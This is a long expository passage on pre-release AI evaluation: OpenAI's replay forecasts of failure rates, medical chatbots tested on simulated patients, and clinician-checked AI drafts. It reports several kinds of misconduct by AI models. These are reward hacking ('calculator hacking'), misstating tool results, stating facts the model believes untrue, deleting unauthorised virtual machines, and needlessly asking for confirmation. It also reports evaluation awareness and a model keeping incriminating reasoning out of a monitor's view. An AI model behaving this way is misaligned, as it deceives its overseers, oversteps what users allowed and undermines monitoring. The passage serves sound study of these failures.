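A forecast is useful only if it beats simpler ones, so Williams and colleagues compared theirs with two others. OpenAI already tests its models on Challenging Prompts, a set of real user messages that made earlier models fail. If the candidate fails on more of these than its predecessor did, the forecast is that the failure will become more common. The set covers nine of the 20 categories. To get an actual rate from it, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models:

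log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on the hard prompts) + β

These rates are rough because they come from a line fitted to only three points. The other competing forecast, which takes no work to make, assumes that GPT-5.4 will fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did.

### Whether a failure would become more common

Williams and colleagues first looked at large changes, where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The nine categories covered by the hard prompts had 13 such changes over three releases. The replays predicted the right direction for 12 of them, and the hard prompts for 7. Across all tracked categories, the replays predicted the right direction for 84% of the large changes.

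Among the 13, the replays were wrong only about sexual content. Both the replays and the hard prompts suggested that GPT-5.2 would produce less of it than GPT-5.1, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 answers.

Three of the hard prompts' six errors concern extremist content. None of the models produced any in response to those prompts, so each comparison was a tie, which the researchers counted as wrong. This is a weakness of the hard prompts, since a test that every model passes can't reveal a change. But without the extremism comparisons, the replays' lead is much smaller, at 9 out of 10 correct versus 7 out of 10 for the hard prompts.

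In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replays were right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, so both did little better than chance. A company finds out which changes were large only after the release, so beforehand it has to judge from the size of the forecast change, which may be wrong.

### How close the forecast rates were

To measure how far a forecast missed, the researchers divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller:

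error = max(forecast ÷ real rate, real rate ÷ forecast)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The error is the factor by which a forecast is too high or too low, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. To avoid dividing by zero when a failure never occurs, the researchers calculate each rate as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of failures and N is the number of answers.

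Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. Much of that correlation arises because some failures are always common and others always rare. In the data that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, the real rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the replay forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates. The correlation is therefore little help in judging whether the replays forecast better than an assumption of no change.

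The researchers had planned a direct test of that question and registered it publicly in advance. They scored each forecast with the formula

−[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate. The score is low if the forecast made the observed number of failures likely and high if it made that number surprising. The replays scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, which means that if neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the replays about two times in three. The hypothesis that the replays would be more accurate overall had failed.

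A selection of the categories shows why the result was so mixed. The figures are failures per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | GPT-5.2's real rate (the no-change forecast) | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Replay |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Replay |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Replay |
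| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No change |
| Stating facts that the model's own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |

The replays correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple, which the no-change forecast could not have done. They also predicted that invented facts would fall by half, but these became more common. The score gives common failures more weight, so these two categories largely cancelled each other out. The replays would have had a better average than the no-change forecast without the invented facts, and a clearly worse one without the false statements about tools.

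Williams and colleagues attribute the result partly to many rates hardly changing, which favors a forecast of no change. The replays also had a fairly constant bias, which hurts accuracy most when the real rate doesn't change. The replays came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They later made the replay setting more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model had been in use for weeks. They first looked at the real failure rates the next day. After that, they found and corrected two errors. One had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. The other was a mistyped rate for invented facts in GPT-5.2, 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change forecast look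 worse.

| Forecasts | Compared with no change (20 categories) | Compared with the hard prompts (9 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| March, before the release | Better in 11, p = 0.64 | Better in 7, p = 0.13 |
| April, with the improved replay setting | Better in 12, p = 0.20 | Better in 8, p = 0.006 |
| Final, after both corrections | Better in 11, p = 0.66 | Better in 6, p = 0.047 |

The forecasts OpenAI had before the release did not significantly beat either alternative. In the final comparison with the hard prompts, the p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues warn against treating this as confirmation because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes.

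### The largest miss: calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, ChatGPT uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do something that earned a reward in training but isn't what the reward was meant to encourage.

The replays predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 answers in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4. The actual rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only 3.2.

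A forecast like this can fail because the test setting differs from the live product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. To separate the two causes, the researchers made another set of replays after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own users. The total error then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

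In the first bracket, only the conversations differ, while the model and test setting stay the same. In the second, the conversations come from the same users but the setting differs. The two kinds of error can cancel out. If the changed conversations double the forecast and the unfaithful setting halves it, the forecast will look perfect.

Across all 20 categories, the largest error from changed conversations was a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the test setting must therefore account for a factor of at least eight (21 / 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that their replays ran the model through different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. Their conclusion is fairly hopeful, since engineers can correct a test setting more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But nobody could have told from the forecast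 of 1.7 alone that it was so much less accurate than the others. A company can find such errors in advance by replaying its current model's conversations and checking whether the replays reproduce the known failure rates.

The replays were more successful with an earlier model, GPT-5.1, in which calculator hacking first appeared. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have revealed the behaviour before that model's release. The replayed conversations came from users of GPT-5, which did not show it, but the candidate model writes the last answer, so its own behaviour can still appear. An audit also needs only enough examples for the pattern to stand out, not an accurate rate, and calculator hacking was more frequent in GPT-5.1 than any other misaligned behaviour was in any model in the study.

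This is still only one failure, a common one that the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit. If a new failure had a real rate of 35.2 per 100,000 and the test setting were as unfaithful as it was for GPT-5.4, the failure would appear about three times in 200,000 replays, and an audit could easily overlook it.

### Changes from week to week

Failure rates also varied while the same model was in use. In the typical category, they differed more between weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and the next. In the categories with the largest changes, the new model made the bigger difference. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings while each model was deployed, so users weren't the only cause of the variation between weeks.

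Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods, which protects against seasonal effects. They now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. The weekly changes also complicate the reviews after a release. If the shop compares one week in March with one week in June, it may mistake ordinary variation for drift, so it should compare several weeks from each month.

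### Whether a model can recognise a replay

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make any simulation misleading. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass and then behave badly with real users. Williams and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2's real conversations, in its replays and in a range of traditional tests.

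OpenAI used three checks for signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. In the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and decided whether it came from a test or from real use. The second searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. The third looked for metagaming, reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the answer.

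| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test by a copy of the model | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions being evaluated | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The alignment tests in the second row check whether a model deceives people, cheats or pursues aims of its own. The real conversations classed as tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

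The replays look much like real use on all three measures, but the contrast with traditional tests is partly due to the choice of tests. The traditional tests included competition mathematics and programming tasks, and the copy of GPT-5.2 recognised them largely by obvious signs such as exam-style questions. OpenAI acknowledges that many of its own traditional evaluations use real conversations, which avoids this problem. The replays also had an advantage because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written the earlier answers. A new candidate has to continue from another model's answers, which might help it recognise the replay as a test.

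The top row of the table shows whether a model can spot a test when asked to. This is slightly different from awareness, because a model may never consider whether it is being tested while it is answering a user.

### Replays in which the model uses tools

Replays are harder when the candidate model can use tools. A model that can edit files or send requests could leak or delete real data, so the replay needs simulated tools that respond as the live systems would.

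Williams and colleagues studied this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. They replayed the tasks with GPT-5.5 as the candidate. Whenever it called a tool, GPT-5.4 made up the response. To keep these responses realistic, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that an identical call could get an identical response, including any temporary faults;
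- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, in which GPT-5.4 could safely run commands;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their responses;
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything.

A model judge then saw the real and simulated endings of a task in random order and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

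The judge was also based on GPT-5.4. Even when it can't distinguish simulated endings from real ones, the simulated endings could still contain too many or too few failures. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 repeat its own past tasks, and the failure rates were similar to the real ones. This check is more important for a company that wants to forecast failures.

The returns shop could do something similar with a copy of its order records from the day of each conversation and a log of past responses from its payment function. The original conversation would help less if the candidate took steps that the old chatbot didn't. For example, if only the candidate looks up the customer's earlier orders, the conversation contains no lookup response to copy.

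### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to use the method and reports the results in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI predicted that the GPT-5.6 Sol model would take seriously unwanted actions in programming tasks more often than GPT-5.5. In one example, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the model, it saw increases of about the same size as in the simulation.

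The fifth step did not go as well. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison with the real rates infeasible. It says it will prioritize such comparisons in future cards. Any company that keeps improving its tests will face this problem, because a forecast can only be checked with the method that produced it. Keeping the old version of the simulation until the review is complete would solve it.

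For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but other results in the card make it harder to interpret.

Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays and Sol's in 2.8%. In the original tasks, which several models had carried out, the figure was 0.76%. Astra may be more inclined to suspect a test anywhere, or something in the replays may reveal that they are tests, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's choices between real and simulated endings. GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge, chose the simulated ending 42.6% of the time, which is fairly close to 50% but below the original study's 49.5%. OpenAI also repeated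 the comparison after excluding every task in which either model had shown awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

The monitor judges misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Astra could therefore have drawn fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour is harder to see, although it also did better in several tests based on its actions.

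### Public conversations for outside auditors

To see how well outside auditors could do with public data, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, they were right 63.9% of the time.

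*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) shows in more detail what an auditor could find this way. In the replays, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use, although people had written the messages two to three years earlier for much older models. The replays predicted failures linked to tools and longer tasks far less accurately, because WildChat contains few such conversations. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

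Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the sharpest decline for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know how sure the model really was.

With public conversations, an auditor can also compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat messages and used GPT-5.4 to judge the answers. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the resulting ranking almost exactly matched Petri's. The researchers aren't sure what the match means, because Petri tests for much more serious misbehaviour. Both methods may be measuring a model's general quality. The researchers also warn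 that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but this doesn't rule out the bias, since o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Failures and conversations that replays leave out

A replay tests one answer at a time. If the old model asked a customer whether there was anything else to exchange, the candidate benefits from that question even if it would never have asked it. A replay can also miss a failure that builds up over several answers, each a little worse than the one before. In preliminary experiments on ChatGPT's general traffic, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but the result may be different for a shop's chatbot.

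The study was also limited to ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. If a shop runs its returns chatbot through the API, for example, these forecasts would not include any of that chatbot's conversations.

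A sample of this size can easily miss rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. An unknown type of failure has to be more common than that to be reliably discovered. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new failure that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 answers from GPT-5.4. A failure has to occur about once in 35,000 answers to be nearly certain to appear that often. The researchers found no new type in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but they could have missed a serious failure that happened once in 100,000 answers.

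The method's findings also depend on its graders. The same grader judges the replays and the real conversations, so a constant error may not affect the comparison between them, but both rates can still be wrong. The grader also counts only failures on OpenAI's list. None of the list's 20 categories covers plain flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025, although the audit for new failures might detect it.

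Almost all the evidence for the method comes from OpenAI, which chose the categories, ran the graders and has an interest in showing that its safety tests work. However, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and published the one that failed, along with a correction that weakened their case. The Decoder's outside report, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, relays the company's figures without testing them. It gives the direction results as 92% and 54% without mentioning that they rest on 13 cases, and it omits the failed comparison with a no-change baseline. Outsiders can repeat the WildChat part with public data, but only OpenAI has the private conversations needed to check the main result.

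## Medical chatbots tested on simulated patients

The developer of a new medical chatbot has no past conversations to replay, and legal and ethical rules restrict the use of other patients' conversations. Many developers therefore test on simulated patients, which are simulated users with symptoms. The stakes are higher than in a shop, and no clinician reads the chatbot's advice before the patient does. A test on simulated patients at Verily, a health technology company, showed that a chatbot too often underestimated how urgent a case was. Researchers at the University of Oxford found that tests on simulated patients poorly predicted how members of the public would fare with the same models.

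### How to build a simulated patient

Developers start from a vignette, a short description of a patient's case. In an invented example, a 46-year-old woman has had sharp chest pain since the morning. It hurts more when she breathes in, and she gets out of breath on the stairs. Her left calf is swollen, and she came home from a long flight three days ago. These signs suggest that a blood clot has travelled from her leg to her lung, so she should go to hospital immediately.

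The language model that plays the woman receives her symptoms and medical history but not the diagnosis, because it could otherwise give the diagnosis away, for instance by asking about clots. *AgentClinic*, a test of medical AI agents, uses this setup.

The developer also needs a rule for when the patient mentions each symptom. In *Collaborative Medical Triage under Uncertainty* (2025), the simulated patient's first message contains only the main complaint, and the patient reveals everything else in answer to questions. The woman would start with her chest pain and mention her calf only if the chatbot asked about her legs. *ELICITED* (2026) separates what the chatbot can see at the start, what the patient can tell it, and what becomes available only later, such as a scan result. It also records when in the conversation the chatbot learned each fact. A grader can then distinguish a chatbot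 that never asked about the calf from one that asked and drew the wrong conclusion.

A vignette can't cover every question a chatbot might ask. If the chatbot asks whether the woman has coughed up blood, the simulated patient has to improvise or say that it doesn't know. Rashidian, Li and colleagues, who built Verily's simulator, let the patient add plausible details that fit the vignette (*AI Agents for Conversational Patient Triage*, 2025). An invented "yes" could make the case more serious than the vignette's writer intended, so whoever decides on the right answer should read the conversation as well as the vignette.

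Rashidian and colleagues tested their simulator on 519 cases drawn from real health records. Two doctors agreed that the simulated patient's answers were consistent with the vignette in 97.7% of the cases. This is good evidence that the simulator's answers match the case it is given, but it doesn't show that a real patient would describe the case in the same way.

To score the chatbot, the developer compares the level of care it recommends with the level that doctors consider right. Advice that isn't urgent enough is called undertriage, and advice that is too urgent is called overtriage. Telling the woman to book an appointment for next week would be undertriage.

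### Verily's test of its symptom-guidance tool

In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) used this simulator to test Verily's Personal Health Assistant, a chatbot that asks adults about their symptoms and recommends immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care at home. The tested version ran on GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model from March 2026, and the researchers allowed no changes to this version once the test began.

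The researchers generated 800 cases from a handbook that nurses use to judge urgency over the telephone, and varied the patients' backgrounds and medical histories. They aimed for 400 urgent cases, 300 non-urgent ones and 100 suited to self-care, so that each type of error had enough chances to appear. An independent doctor checked 200 of the cases. After they removed duplicates and two patients under 18, 772 cases remained.

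The researchers used the handbook only to get a suitable mix of cases. To establish the right answers, they assigned each case to five doctors, who worked independently and did not see the chatbot's recommendation. Every case received at least three ratings. The most common rating became the right answer, and ties between two levels of care generally went to the more urgent one. This method classed 406 cases as urgent, 305 as non-urgent and 59 as suited to self-care. The remaining two had no usable answer.

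The doctors also read the simulated conversations, some of which contained wording that directly implied a level of care. A doctor who saw a remark about going straight to the emergency department, for example, could have copied that answer instead of judging the case. The researchers removed such wording by hand, which kept the doctors' ratings independent, but the chatbot would already have read any such remark the simulated patient made.

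Before the analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues set a limit for each type of error. To pass, the chatbot needed a 95% confidence interval that lay entirely below the limit.

| Error | Cases | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case, less urgent advice | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | 4.6–9.8% | 5% | Failed |
| Non-urgent case, advice to stay at home | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | 14.2–23.2% | 15% | Failed |
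| Non-urgent or self-care case, advice too urgent | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | 8.0–14.7% | 30% | Passed |

The first limit was stricter than it looks, since the chatbot could make at most 11 such errors in the 406 urgent cases (2.7%) and still pass. Of the 28 cases it got wrong, it recommended a non-urgent appointment in 27 and self-care in one.

Most of these errors occurred in cases where the doctors disagreed. The doctors were unanimous about 312 of the urgent cases, and the chatbot underestimated only 3 of those. It underestimated 25 of the other 94, or 27%. Some of these may have been defensible judgments, especially as the researchers counted ties as the more urgent level. But when they counted ties as the less urgent level, the overall rate of underestimation was still 5.6%.

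If Verily had tested only cases on which all the doctors agreed, the chatbot would have met all three limits. A developer could easily make that choice in good faith, because a case with an undisputed answer seems like a better test question. But the test would then leave out the unclear cases, in which patients may most need advice.

The test worked, since the company found a serious weakness in its own product and published it. Error rates could still be higher in real use, because the chatbot received a detailed medical history for every simulated patient, including a visit to a doctor in the past 12 months, which many young adults would not have had. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that real patients may leave things out, use unexpected words or change their story. They call for a study with real users before wider clinical use.

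### People and models in the Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested chatbots in conversations with people. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten medical cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to this choice.

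Three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as that of Britain's National Health Service. Each group provided 600 responses. The trial took place between August and October 2024, so its models are now several generations old.

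The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models, with no person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
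| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the groups with a chatbot. The difference in choosing the level of care was not statistically significant. The models could identify a relevant condition in almost every case, but access to one gave people no measurable advantage over searching the web.

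The gap between the models alone and the people who used them is much larger for conditions than for the level of care. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, against less than 34.5% for their users. For the level of care, which matters more for a patient's immediate safety, the models were right in only 56.3% of cases, against less than 44.2% for users. Part of the gap in conditions may also come from the scoring, because participants named 1.33 conditions on average and a model that gave a longer list would have had more chances of a match.

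### How a correct answer gets lost

An invented conversation about the woman with chest pain shows how this can happen. A participant playing her writes that it hurts to breathe in and asks whether she could have pulled a muscle. She doesn't mention the swollen calf or the flight, because neither seems related to her chest pain. The model replies that a pulled muscle is quite possible, and that a chest infection or a blood clot in the lung could also cause such pain. It tells her to get help if the pain gets worse. She decides she has pulled a muscle and stays at home.

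The participant erred by leaving out the two facts that pointed to a clot, although a patient can hardly be expected to know which facts matter. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the real conversations and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

The model failed to ask about other symptoms or recent travel. Models in the trial also made more obvious mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American telephone number and the Australian emergency number.

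A third kind of error arises in the exchange between them. The model listed the clot last of three possibilities, with no sign that it should be ruled out first. The participant had also steered the answer by asking about a pulled muscle. In the trial, several participants mainly asked narrow questions like this, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

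The figures in the table roughly suggest that more information was lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition than before. Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell from about 95% when the model had the full case to 69% when it had to rely on a participant, and then to less than 35% in the participants' final answers.

Verily's test could not detect this second loss because it scored the chatbot's recommendation, not the patient's decision. The chatbot recommends a single level of care, which leaves patients less room for error than a list of possible conditions would, but a patient could still decide that the advice to go to hospital was exaggerated.

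### Simulated participants in the same trial

Bean and colleagues then repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They instructed it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and add no symptoms to the vignette. Unlike Verily's simulated patients, it also had to make the final decision. It discussed each case ten times with each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations.

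The simulated participants chose the right level of care in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. Both figures are higher than those for people, just as agents in the shop and airline tests usually did better with simulated customers than with real ones. The simulation did reproduce some of the loss in accuracy, since the models alone had named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases.

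The simulation was much worse at predicting which cases people would find difficult. When simulated participants did 10 percentage points better on one case than on another at choosing the level of care, people did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming a condition, the simulated and human results were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten cases, but a developer who used the simulation to decide which cases needed work could easily have chosen the wrong ones.

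The simulated participants also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, they chose the right level of care either in all ten conversations or in none. Ten conversations about the same case therefore amounted to little more than one independent test.

### Whether better models would close the gap

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer or specialised models would probably score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. Results from 2026 show progress in the models' own accuracy. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended exactly the right level of care in 77.3% of its answers to questions about breathing problems. Its advice wasn't urgent enough in 4.7% of all answers, and in 8.0% of those about high-risk cases. The questions differ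 from the Oxford cases, so the scores aren't directly comparable, and no patient had to decide what to tell the model.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health chatbot. According to the summary in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the chatbot advised patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also changed far more often when the description included relatives or friends who played down the symptoms, and most of these changes were towards less urgent care.

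The best evidence that a chatbot can recover missing information comes from Google. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms rather than playing a role, to one of five chatbots built on Gemini. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average 27.57% more accurate. Two of these four asked the standard questions that doctors learn, and two chose their own. The difference in accuracy between these approaches was small enough to be due to chance.

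Such an interview would probably have brought up the calf in the conversation about the chest pain, which would address the first loss in the Oxford trial. However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it, so their result provides little evidence about the second loss. They could also check accuracy only for the 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis, and they relied on those people to report it correctly.

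None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison between a model alone, people using the model, and people without it. Newer chatbots may have narrowed the gap, but a higher score for the model alone is not enough to show this.

### Whether better simulated patients would help

The simulated participants at Oxford had short, general instructions, and a more detailed simulator can reveal failures they would miss. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that people in India, South Africa and Kenya use on WhatsApp. Local staff compared the simulated patients with samples of real conversations and asked for changes until they judged the patients representative. The simulated patients mixed languages, gave vague answers and revealed their symptoms gradually. They also played symptoms down, as a frightened patient or one who can't afford to miss work might.

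The chatbots often recognised an emergency at first but then withdrew their advice, even though the patient added no new medical information. In one conversation, a woman 32 weeks pregnant noticed her baby moving less. When she suggested that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot agreed that this could be normal. The failure occurred with both MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, and general-purpose models. The tests exposed it because the simulated patients did not always accept the first answer.

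Because Mittal and colleagues told the simulated patients to play down their symptoms, the test shows that this failure happens but not how often it would happen with real patients. The first two authors work for UserTrace, the company behind the testing framework, so they have an interest in showing that it finds faults.

A simulator can also test how much a chatbot depends on the patient's choice of words. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) gave simulated patients different levels of health literacy, the ability to understand and use medical information. A patient with high literacy might name a drug and its dose, while one with low literacy might mention only a morning pill for nerves. The chatbot, which helps to choose antidepressants, ranked the right medical concept first 81.9% of the time for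 the most literate patients and 47.6% for the least literate. Its recommendations were also less accurate for patients with lower literacy. A developer could use this result to improve the chatbot even if the simulated patients only roughly resemble real ones.

It is harder to make simulated patients vary as much as real people do. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 language models with real people who had answered psychiatric questionnaires. Among respondents with the same total score, real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients' answers. On most questionnaires, the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a moderate level, whereas real people with the same score may have quite different symptoms. Larger models, step-by-step reasoning, different prompts and published patient profiles reduced the problem but did not remove it. The questionnaires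 measure symptoms, not behaviour in conversation, but the result is consistent with the uniform decisions at Oxford.

### What to test with people

Simulated patients test the advice a chatbot gives based on the information it obtains. Only a trial with people can test what they choose to disclose, whether they understand the advice and what they do next. Bean and colleagues recommend such trials before any public release.

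Developers still need simulations, partly because emergencies are rare among ordinary users. Verily could include about 400 urgent cases in its test without putting anyone at risk. A trial in which people bring their own symptoms would need many more participants to include that many emergencies, and the researchers would have to wait for a doctor's diagnosis to know whether the chatbot was right. Trials with invented cases, as at Oxford, avoid both problems, but their participants are playing a role, like those in the shop tests, and aren't in pain or afraid.

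A developer can combine the two methods by giving people some of the cases from the simulation and recording what they disclose, what the chatbot recommends and what they decide. If the woman with chest pain mentions her calf and the chatbot still recommends self-care, the model's medical judgment needs work. If she never mentions it and the chatbot never asks, the developer should improve the interview. If the chatbot tells her to go to hospital and she stays at home, the developer should find out whether she misunderstood the advice or didn't believe it.

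## AI-drafted replies to patients, checked by clinicians

Many hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor, nurse or pharmacist decides what to send. This review gives patients a safeguard they lack when a medical chatbot advises them directly. A faulty draft does no harm if the clinician corrects it, so hospitals have to test the drafts and the clinicians' review together.

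### From the patient's message to the reply

Patients write through a portal, a secure website or app connected to the hospital's electronic records. Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies in April 2023. According to the American Society of Nephrology's statement *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, many American health systems have since introduced the feature widely.

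*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford used AI to draft replies to patients. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted each message into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then drafted a reply using that category's prompt, the message, patient details such as age and allergies, and the note from the last visit. The clinician saw the draft beside the patient's message and could click "start with draft" or "start blank reply".

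*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes several drafts from the University of California San Diego alongside the replies physicians sent. One patient had been losing weight on a medicine and mentioned that the pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose. The draft offered to prescribe that dose and recommended an appointment to discuss it. The physician kept the draft's friendly remarks about the Fourth of July and a trip to Thailand but, instead of offering the prescription, warned that the dose was fairly high and asked about side effects.

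At San Diego, the software by default ended replies with a statement that the named physician had reviewed and edited the text. Because the statement was automatic, it is not evidence of how carefully the physician had read the draft.

Among replies that start from a draft, the share sent with an error from the draft is

e × m

where e is the share of drafts that contain an error and m is the share of those errors that clinicians miss. Most studies have measured the quality of the drafts or how clinicians use them, and very few have measured m.

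### Live and simulated studies

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, all from the United States. Seven took place in live record systems, all using GPT-4 within Epic's software. The other 16 used invented messages or past messages with identifying details removed.

| | Live systems (7 studies) | Simulated settings (16 studies) |
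|---|---|---|
| Main measurements | Use of drafts, editing, time, clinicians' workload and opinions | Accuracy, completeness, empathy, possible harm, readers' preferences |
| Main findings | Clinicians used 12–20% of drafts in three pilots; no significant change in reply time; lower reported workload | Information often as good as in clinicians' replies, and often more empathy; a few dangerous drafts |

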